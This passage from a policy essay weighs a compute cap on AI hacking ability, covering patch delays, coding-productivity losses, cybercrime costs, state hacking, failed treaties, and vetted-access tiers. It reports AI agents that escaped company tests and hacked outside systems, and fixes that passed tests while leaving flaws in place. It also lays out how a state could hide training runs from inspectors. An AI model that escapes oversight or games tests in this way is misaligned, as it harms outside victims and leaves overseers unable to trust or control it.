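Slowing individual attacks with a cap wouldn't help these organisations much. If attackers need four days to exploit a published flaw, as in the BeyondTrust case, and a typical organisation needs 43 days to install the fix, it is exposed for 39 days. If a better model let attackers exploit the flaw immediately, the organisation would be exposed for only four more days, an increase of about a tenth.

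The number of flaws that attackers can exploit may matter much more. At present they use a small fraction of the flaws available. If they are limited by the labour of writing reliable exploits, a model that wrote them cheaply could let attackers use thousands more flaws, and organisations that patch slowly would be exposed to most of them. Exploit writing is also the ability that a cap could most plausibly keep rare.

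There is some evidence for such a limit. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in the two previous years, even though there were far more flaws to choose from. They may have lacked the labour to exploit more, or they may already have had all the flaws they needed. As good exploit-writing models spread, the share of flaws exploited should rise if labour was the limit and stay low if attackers already had enough.

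A cap might give defenders useful extra time. By the earlier estimate, it would stretch the doubling time of AI time horizons from 3.6 months to between 5 and 7.5 months. An ability that was a year away would be 17 to 25 months away. A utility that updates its systems every quarter would get between one and four extra rounds of updates before facing that ability.

Defenders could use that time to fix the flaws that current models can find. Hinton reports that Cisco Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code, and curl's experience suggests that well-searched software becomes harder to find flaws in. If so, it would be better for the next generation of models to arrive after the current flaws are gone than while thousands are waiting for a fix. But a delay would do little for organisations that don't use it, and organisations have been taking longer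 to install fixes. A hospital would also need more than a year's delay, and a lot of money, to replace its old scanners.

### The models defenders would lose

A cap on training would still let people run today's models on more code and at lower cost, so the search speed s would keep rising. It would not stop the backlog of possible flaws from growing, and Anthropic alone already has more than 30,000 that no outside firm has checked.

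Defenders would meanwhile go without models that might shorten R. Models can already do part of this work. Anthropic's *Claude Security* advertises a service that drafts a fix for each confirmed flaw and leaves the decision to a person. The systems in DARPA's 2025 competition repaired most of the planted flaws they found.

Models have had less success with difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex vulnerabilities in real software. They varied the instructions and the amount of help, and in some set-ups let the models check and revise their work. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Some fixes closed only one of several routes, and others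 passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. The researchers conclude that skilled engineers still have to supervise such repairs.

The models aren't very good at fixing things, but that seems to me more a reason to worry about what defenders would lose under a cap than a reason not to.

Current models are good at finding flaws and poor at repairing the hard ones, and a cap would hold them at roughly that point. This matches the case in the library example where searching gets faster and R stays the same.

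Better models might not change this, because they can't give a volunteer maintainer more free time or let a water company switch off its pumps for an update. But they could send the maintainer fewer false alarms and supply fixes that work. Someone could easily test how much defenders have to lose from a cap by giving Mierczuk and colleagues' six flaws to GPT-6.2 Astra and seeing whether it repairs many more of them than GPT-5.5 did.

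## What it would cost to limit AI coding ability

A cap low enough to keep exploit writing rare would also hold back ordinary coding models. Much of the resulting loss would be software that people would have written with better models. The estimates below leave out losses in medicine, science and office work, so the total loss would be higher.

### Freezing, slowing and withdrawing

If models are frozen at today's level, programmers lose nothing on the first day, because they keep their current tools. After a year, their models are a year older than the ones they would otherwise have had, and the gap keeps widening.

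A slowdown would set programmers back less than a freeze would. If a cap lengthened the doubling time of time horizons from 3.6 months to between 5 and 7.5, as estimated earlier, a year of capped progress would equal between 12 × 3.6 / 7.5 = 5.8 and 12 × 3.6 / 5 = 8.6 months of uncapped progress. After the first year, programmers would be about three to six months behind where they would have been without a cap, roughly a quarter to half of the 12-month gap under a freeze.

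Withdrawing models that people already use is different, because the whole cost arrives at once.

Under a freeze or a slowdown, AI coding would still get cheaper. The cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks in Aider, a programming test, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A compute cap would allow many such savings.

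### How much of the AI business is coding

Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of the scale of the cost. It was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026), and in the third quarter alone it was $16.8 billion (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). By 31 October, revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

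Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue has to be estimated. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (2026) puts Claude Code's annualized revenue in February at $2.5 billion. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was then about $19 billion, so Claude Code accounted for roughly 13%. That is a low estimate of coding's share, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' products.

Usage figures suggest a larger share. Coding was the top use of Claude in February, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026). Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) reports that coding is moving from the chat website to automated work through the API, the interface that programs use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50%, according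 to *State of AI* (2026).

Programmers also spend far more per head than other users. Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026.

If coding brings in 35% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, customers pay Anthropic $28 billion to $40 billion a year for it. Claude received more than 60% of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of the period studied. If Claude's share of the whole market is 60%, total spending on AI coding is roughly $50 billion to $70 billion a year. This estimate is rough because OpenRouter's customers may not be typical and other companies' coding tools have grown since that period.

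These sums are a poor measure of what a freeze would cost. Customers would keep paying for the existing models, so most of the revenue would continue. But customers often get much more from a tool than they pay for it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the developers in He and colleagues' study each increased their monthly output by about 18 code changes, while spending on Claude Code rose by $814 per developer. That is about $45 per extra change, probably less than an engineer earns in an hour, though it excludes the time colleagues spent reviewing the changes.

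Revenue is a better guide to the cost of withdrawing models. If states withdrew every model released since April 2026, Anthropic's revenue might at worst fall from $81 billion a year to its earlier rate of $19 billion. The $62 billion difference probably overstates the loss, because many customers would have come without the newer models and would accept an older one.

### What the extra code is worth

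In June 2025, the company in He and colleagues' study told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Among the 802 developers studied, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. They consider this company an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit AI spending. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant.

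*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using all three generations of AI coding tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and finished releases by 30%. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces also grew, but total use of new apps did not.

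The two studies suggest different losses because they measure different stages of the work. A pull request still has to pass review and go into a release that somebody wants. At the company in He and colleagues' study, each reviewer's load doubled. Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work at the later stages limits the gains from faster coding. But they don't cover software that companies use only internally, so they may miss some of the benefit.

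Their estimate of how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort, an elasticity of 0.25, has a striking consequence. For a single stage in which the two matter equally (an assumption made here for illustration), output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%. If this is roughly right, a freeze would cost little, because most of the benefit of faster coding has already arrived.

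The conclusion changes if better models can also review code. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Models that reviewed code as reliably as a good engineer would remove the bottleneck, and a cap that prevented them would mean giving up much more.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) gives an older and even lower estimate, attributing a 3.6% rise in online code contributions to AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026) dates that gain to the end of 2024, before today's coding agents.

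To convert these results into dollars, suppose that the world spends $1.5 trillion a year on programmers ($60,000 for each of 25 million people) and that a freeze would forgo one year's gain at the pace each study found. Under these assumptions, the estimated cost of a freeze depends heavily on the choice of study.

| Study | Gain | Gain per year | Value forgone per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | 3.6% more code in about two and a half years | 1.4% | $21 billion |
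| Demirer and colleagues | 30% more releases in about four years | 6.8% | $100 billion |
| He and colleagues | 46% more pull requests in under a year | 46% | $690 billion |

The last figure is much too high as an estimate of the loss from a freeze. Most of the gain at the company He and colleagues studied grew with the developers' accumulated use of AI, and developers could keep learning with frozen models. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of new models and couldn't. An invented release date appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did.

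The newest model they considered was Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so this company could probably keep most of its gains even if states withdrew every model released since April. The drafters of a cap most need to know how much the later models, which are better at hacking, add to programming, but none of the three studies measures this.

### What cyberattacks cost

Estimates of yearly losses from cybercrime differ by a factor of more than 600. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted $16.6 billion for 2024. The security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put worldwide losses at about $945 billion in 2020. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm, forecast $10.5 trillion for 2025.

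The FBI's total is the sum of losses that victims report, and most of those victims are American. Much of it is fraud that needs no break-in, such as fake investments. Ransomware accounts for only about $12 million, because many victims don't report it and the figure leaves out lost business. The total is therefore too low as an estimate of worldwide losses, but it also includes a lot of crime that a cap on hacking ability wouldn't prevent.

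The larger estimates have the opposite problem. They include losses that are hard to price, such as stolen designs and lost productivity, and a few enormous guesses can dominate the total. Cybersecurity Ventures made its forecast in 2020 by assuming losses would grow 15% a year. The result is larger than the economy of any country except the United States and China. Security companies also benefit from alarming numbers.

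None of the three separates out attacks in which an AI model did the hacking, so that share has to be assumed. Even if all 17 organisations in the 2025 extortion campaign had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million. But published cases like this are little help in estimating the share, because nobody knows how many AI-run attacks go unnoticed.

Past averages can also miss rare disasters. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a destructive Russian attack in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments network that would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years.

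### A break-even calculation

A cap pays for itself if

s × L > V

where L is the yearly loss that models above the cap would cause, s is the share of it that the cap would prevent, and V is the yearly value forgone. L should be a net figure, after subtracting the attacks that defenders would have stopped with the same models.

For a freeze, L is the damage that models stronger than today's would cause. The table uses the $945 billion estimate for all cyber losses and the two lower values of V. The percentages are assumptions. The share prevented is well below 100% because attackers could keep using existing models, and developers would eventually train better ones under the cap.

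| Input | Unfavourable to a cap | Favourable to a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cyber losses caused by models above the cap | 2% | 20% |
| L | $19 billion | $189 billion |
| s | 25% | 60% |
| s × L | $4.7 billion | $113 billion |
| V | $100 billion | $21 billion |

The freeze costs about 21 times as much as it saves in the unfavourable case, but saves about five times as much as it costs in the favourable case.

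The result depends mostly on L. In the favourable case, the freeze still saves more than it costs if s falls to 25%, and only just does if V rises to $100 billion, but it doesn't if L falls to $19 billion. L is also even less certain than the table suggests. If the FBI's $16.6 billion were the right total for all losses, even a freeze that prevented every attack would cost more than it saved. With Cybersecurity Ventures' total, L would be eleven times higher in both columns.

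Rearranging the formula gives L > V / s. For the limit to be worth its cost, stronger models would have to cause at least $35 billion of damage a year in the favourable case and $400 billion in the unfavourable one. The lower figure equals the damage from three to four NotPetya attacks a year. Ordinary ransomware attacks on small companies probably won't add that much.

A small chance of a catastrophe could justify a freeze. If stronger models raised the yearly probability of Lloyd's payments disaster by three percentage points, they would add 0.03 × $3.5 trillion, or about $105 billion, to L. That alone would justify a freeze in the favourable case but not in the unfavourable one. People who disagree about a cap may therefore agree about everyday cybercrime and differ mainly over the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody has a good way to measure.

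A slowdown delays useful and harmful abilities together, but it could still be better than a freeze. Developers at He and colleagues' company needed about nine months of practice with AI to double their output, so getting a new model a few months late might harm them relatively little.

Withdrawal is the hardest to justify. If 35% to 50% of Anthropic's $62 billion loss came from coding, V would be at least $22 billion to $31 billion, before counting other companies' losses or what customers gain beyond the price. Copies of open-weight models would remain in circulation, so s would probably be low. If s were 25%, the withdrawn models would already have to be causing roughly $90 billion to $120 billion of damage a year to justify withdrawal, and publicly documented damage is far below that.

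### Who would pay and who would gain

AI companies and their investors would bear much of the cost of a freeze. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, it would take in only about $340 billion by then. PYMNTS notes that Anthropic must pay most of an earlier total, $518 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Revenue could keep growing under a freeze as more people adopted the existing models, but the company has planned for much more business than it has today. If it couldn't pay, its suppliers would share the loss.

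Under a freeze, slower developers could catch up with the leaders and then compete on price, which would benefit customers.

Sellers of ordinary software could also gain from a limit, because better coding models let customers build their own tools instead of buying them. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the product with AI. National figures show little sign of this yet, as purchased software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025.

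The studies differ on which programmers would lose most from a limit. Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced programmers got nearly all the gains from AI, while He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority below management.

A limit would mainly benefit people who might otherwise have suffered an attack, many of whom have never bought an AI model. A hospital patient whose operation goes ahead because nobody shut down the computers has no way to pay a developer for holding back. The high price programmers will pay for a better model is therefore weak evidence that the world should want it, because that price doesn't reflect what patients would lose in an attack.

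## Why states might refuse or accept a limit on cyber capability

A compute cap needs the consent of governments, and the governments whose consent matters most run some of the world's best hacking operations. By agreeing to a cap, they would give up better tools for work they do every day.

### What hacking gives a state

Most state hacking is for intelligence. In 2024, American officials discovered that a Chinese state group called Salt Typhoon had broken into several US telephone companies. The group could see who was calling whom and intercept some calls by people in politics.

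States also use hacking for sabotage that stops short of war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges by making them spin at damaging speeds while the control room showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

Hackers can also prepare for a possible war. In February 2024, US agencies reported that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to cause disruption in a crisis. China denies involvement.

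AI models could let an agency pursue many more targets with the same staff, but they are less suited to operations that have to stay hidden for years. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's NCSC found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

### How three governments treat AI hacking

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) commits the US administration to offensive as well as defensive operations. The administration wants to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" and to give private companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. Defense One (2026) reports that the administration credits its cyber forces with helping in the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

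Analysts disagree about how new this is. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* calls the emphasis on striking first a major departure. Lawfare finds the language much more aggressive but sees continuity with the 2023 strategy, except in the role for private companies. Neither reading suggests that the government wants limits on its own hacking.

The US military's Cyber Command has already appointed its first AI officer to bring AI into both attack and defence, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It also received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026 and is building systems that let operators switch between models, including foreign ones, so that it doesn't depend on any one developer. The Decoder quotes a former deputy commander who considers the command's AI task force necessary.

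The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos for offensive operations. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that about six Anthropic employees work inside the agency. At the time, the government was fighting Anthropic in court, as Semafor notes, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". If the reports are right, the NSA valued the model enough to use it despite the government's dispute with Anthropic. But Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, cautions that it is unclear whether the NSA uses Mythos in live operations.

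Britain is more open about having an offensive cyber force than about what the force does. The National Cyber Force combines staff from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Around its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government announced a new military command for cyber operations and more than £1 billion for an AI-assisted targeting system. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship finds a threat, and the armed forces disable the threat with an aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation.

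China publishes much less. It created a separate Cyberspace Force within its military in April 2024. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 presents China as a leader in governing cyberspace and military AI but does not describe China's own offensive operations. The evidence that Chinese agencies use AI for hacking comes mainly from accusers such as Anthropic, which attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state group. China has also made accusations of its own, and in October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time.

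### Why a state might refuse

Arms control is easier for weapons that states hope never to use. A nuclear missile stays in its silo, so a limit on new missiles doesn't interrupt anyone's daily work. But intelligence agencies use hacking all the time, and political leaders would notice if they stopped getting the reports it produces.

Secrecy also makes bargaining hard. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles without making them useless, but a zero-day stops working once a rival learns of it and fixes the flaw. So neither side can show what it is giving up, and each will suspect the other of keeping more.

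A state that keeps a promise not to hack loses intelligence at once and can't easily check that its rival is doing the same. Cheating brings immediate gains and may go undetected for years, as the Volt Typhoon case suggests.

Governments can also truthfully describe the same model as defensive. CPO Magazine reports that the NSA is believed to have used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems. A flaw the agency finds in widely used software might also exist on a rival's computers. The agency can report the flaw to the software's maker or keep it for an attack, and an inspector who knew only that the agency had searched for flaws couldn't tell which it would do.

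**Exemptions.** A government might accept a cap for companies if its own agencies were exempt. That could make a treaty much easier to sign, but it would leave the strongest attackers free to train whatever they liked. It would cause other problems too:

- Other people could steal an agency's model. In 2017, unknown hackers published EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had developed and kept secret. North Korean hackers soon used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russia used it in NotPetya.
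- A large secret data centre would be legal. Inspectors who found one could no longer treat it as evidence of cheating, and a company could do forbidden training there under a military contract.
- Hospitals and software maintainers would have to defend themselves with capped models against agencies that had uncapped ones.

Miotti's draft treaty covers military systems as well as civilian ones. This would prevent attacks better than exempting military systems, but it would probably be harder to get states to accept.

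President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. They therefore think the US should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development.

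An equal cap would probably suit China better than the United States. It would stop the US from using its extra chips for larger training runs, while China could still catch up through better methods. The US would be giving up part of its lead in exchange for security, and Trump's stated position is that the lead itself provides that security. China would give up less capability, but it would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

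### What happened to earlier agreements

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments, the members added controls on systems used to create, deliver and operate "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it.

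Security researchers objected that they share this kind of technology whenever they explain a serious flaw to someone abroad. In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed strict rules, received hundreds of mostly critical comments and withdrew the proposal. Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. The members added exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks in 2017, and the American rules took effect only in 2022.

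It took more than eight years to write rules that spared most defensive work. Even then, the controls applied only to exports, so they didn't stop any government from building its own hacking tools. China also isn't a member.

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither the US nor the Chinese government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. The security company FireEye later found that intrusions by 72 groups it suspected were Chinese had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than five in May 2016.

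Most of the fall came before the agreement, so it is weaker evidence of the agreement's success than it appears. The US had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions, while Xi was reorganising the military. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and prosecutors had charged two more alleged state hackers. The agreement may have helped for a year or two, when China had other reasons to cut back.

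In 2015, a group of experts from 20 countries, including the US, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online. One is that states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. In December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on members to follow the norms. That same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the US later charged Russian military officers over the attack. All UN members have since endorsed the norms, which give governments a shared standard for criticising an attack but don't provide for inspections or automatic penalties.

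Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the market in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025, more than 20 states, not including China or Russia, backed a voluntary code of practice on matters such as how governments buy these tools and oversee their use. The code accepts that states may use hacking tools lawfully, so it is closer to a set of rules for responsible buyers than to a limit on capability.

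None of the four agreements limited what a state could develop for its own use. The 2015 undertaking was probably the most effective, at least briefly. It covered one narrow practice, the US backed it with credible threats, and private companies could observe at least some of the violations. A compute cap would be much broader and would need better monitoring than any of these agreements.

### Why states might accept

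The United States and China both have hospitals, power companies and old software that they can't repair quickly. Each may gain less from attacking the other with stronger models than it would lose if everyone had them. A cap would require their agencies to give up future improvements but let them keep their current models, stolen passwords and thousands of skilled people.

Criminals are also a problem that states share. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the November talks, reports Xi's statement that cooperation against telephone and online fraud has produced good results and could go further. Governments have much less reason to protect criminals' access to hacking models than to protect their own.

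Preventing runaway AI agents may be the strongest interest that the United States and China share. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cites models that escaped from companies' tests and hacked outsiders as a reason for the two countries to buy time. Such an accident could also start a conflict. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for three days in July, and OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents might be its own. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the Chinese government might have spent that week believing that the US government was responsible.

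A training cap also has an advantage over a ban on hacking, because a state has to train a forbidden model before it can use it. Suppose stronger models are worth *b* a month to a state and others discover its cheating after *T* months. By secretly breaking a promise not to hack, it gains *b* × *T* before discovery. If it breaks a training cap and needs *d* months to train the model, it gains only

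*b* × (*T* − *d*)

and nothing if inspectors stop the run before it ends. A six-month run that they find in the fifth month would be a waste of money. But if they find it in the seventh month, the state already has the model and can hide copies. The argument therefore depends on inspectors noticing the training *early*.

### How easily a state could hide training

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, partly because one company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that hiding an unapproved run from inspectors inside the data centres would be like taking off from an airport without the controllers noticing. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that outsiders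 can audit limits on frontier development.

The comparison with an airport works for a large, declared data centre, but someone trying to cheat might prefer many small, undeclared ones. MIRI found that its own draft agreement was vulnerable to this. The draft already banned linking small clusters to train a large model, but someone could have hidden thousands of chips in groups just below the registration threshold.

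Slow internet connections make this difficult because the clusters have to exchange updates to the model's parameters. For a model with 80 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 160 gigabytes. Sending it takes nearly a minute at 25 gigabits a second, the agreement's limit on connections between unregistered machines, and more than 20 minutes at one gigabit a second. But some training methods now let each cluster work alone for many steps between exchanges.

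MIRI responded by adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Training with standard methods takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a cluster at the limit can hold at most about 80 billion parameters. The original rule counted only speed, so it would have allowed about 50 older A100 chips, which are a third as fast as H100s but can have just as much memory. The new rule allows only 16 of those A100s. By MIRI's estimate, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and makes an evader use five times as many sites.

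MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so somebody would probably report it. This argument is persuasive for a frontier-scale project, but a cap against hacking might have to forbid much smaller runs. The table shows how many unregistered clusters of 16 H100s it would take to complete a run in one year, with costs based on the earlier price of $500,000 per cluster. At 40% of rated speed, the clusters are about as efficient as a good data centre, while 10% allows for heavy losses from slow connections.

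| Hidden run | Clusters at 40% of rated speed | Clusters at 10% | Cost of the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 | 20 | $2.5–10 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 | 200 | $25–100 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 | 2,000 | $250 million–$1 billion |

An intelligence agency could afford any of these and is used to running secret sites. Inspectors would have to find almost every chip. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors found 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for 625 clusters of 16 chips each. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed to train a model with a given hacking ability, so the training run would get easier to hide every year.

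Further training of an existing model is even harder to detect. MIRI's agreement allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training for an older model, which a cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of rated speed could do in about six months. A state could use the whole allowance to train the model on hacking tasks. In a registered data centre, this training might look like normal use, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on tasks and scoring the results.

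The UN advisers describe tamper-resistant meters for power and network traffic, but these can't show what the chips are calculating. More sophisticated checks built into the chips would take years to introduce, with expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The advisers also warn that a developer could rent computing power in another country, and that inspections might expose military secrets. Among other remedies, they suggest that rivals build and guard data centres together.

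Large training runs are easier to detect than hacking, but this advantage is much smaller for runs that are small or build on an existing model. A high cap would be easier to verify but would prevent less hacking. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification research as a relatively suitable subject for rivals to study together, so they could start on it before agreeing to any limit.

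### What Trump and Xi discussed in 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither government trusted the other's reasons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

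Hacking was on the American agenda for AI safety talks with China from the start. *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (Reuters, 2026) cites a source who said the US wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that AI companies "police themselves" and share information. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out chip export controls, which would be central to any bargain over computing power.

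Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. According to China, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and Trump supported more cooperation. But *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had told the UN two days earlier that the US would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Hours before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

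Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account of the meeting doesn't mention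 this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Even a binding version of the rule Bessent described, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", would hardly limit hacking. Espionage isn't usually a major military operation, and even if it were, GTG-1002 would have complied, since people chose its targets and approved each escalation.

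Neither side's account of the November meeting mentions a limit on training. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent also argued that staying ahead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is close to the opposite of the reasoning behind a cap. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, but a compute cap would need a large change in American policy. An incident channel is much easier to accept because it restricts nobody's models, and it could stop an accident like the one at Hugging Face from turning into a conflict.

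### The position of middle powers

The US and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so for most other countries a cap would mainly restrict foreign projects. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. A cap would slow that growth and might let a group of smaller countries train a competitive model together.

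Middle powers also have good reason to want fewer strong hacking models. They face the same attacks as the two large powers but depend on foreign companies for the best defensive AI, and the American export directive of June 2026 showed that they can lose access to it within days. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

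Countries other than the United States and China would have some influence over a treaty. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines for producing them. Any country with large data centres could also undermine a cap by renting them to foreign developers. Under a cap that exempted American and Chinese agencies, these other countries would give up better defensive models and still face attackers whose models were not capped, so they would have good reason to cooperate only if there were no such exemption.

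## Vetted access to capable models as an alternative

Vetted access lets developers train the most dangerous hacking models, which a compute cap is meant to prevent, but limits their strongest security abilities to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. It doesn't require a treaty, and Anthropic and OpenAI already do this.

### How vetting works

Security staff and criminals often ask a model for the same thing. Anthropic sorts security requests to Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, into four classes:

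- **Prohibited:** for example, writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system, or hiding from security software.
- **High-risk dual use:** writing exploits, moving through a network, or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.
- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other models can find too.
- **Benign:** debugging, studying logs, or installing fixes.

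Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, do high-risk work every day. Their requests to a model look like an attacker's, but the owner of the target has agreed to the attack. A model usually can't confirm that consent from the request, so the AI company vets the person.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a known, serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A default user who asked for an exploit got a refusal or a safer alternative, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. A vetted user got a working exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but the model wouldn't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group of specialists, prepared the live attack and confirmed that it worked on a test server.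 OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so it was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5.

The programme now runs under the name Daybreak. OpenAI describes these levels:

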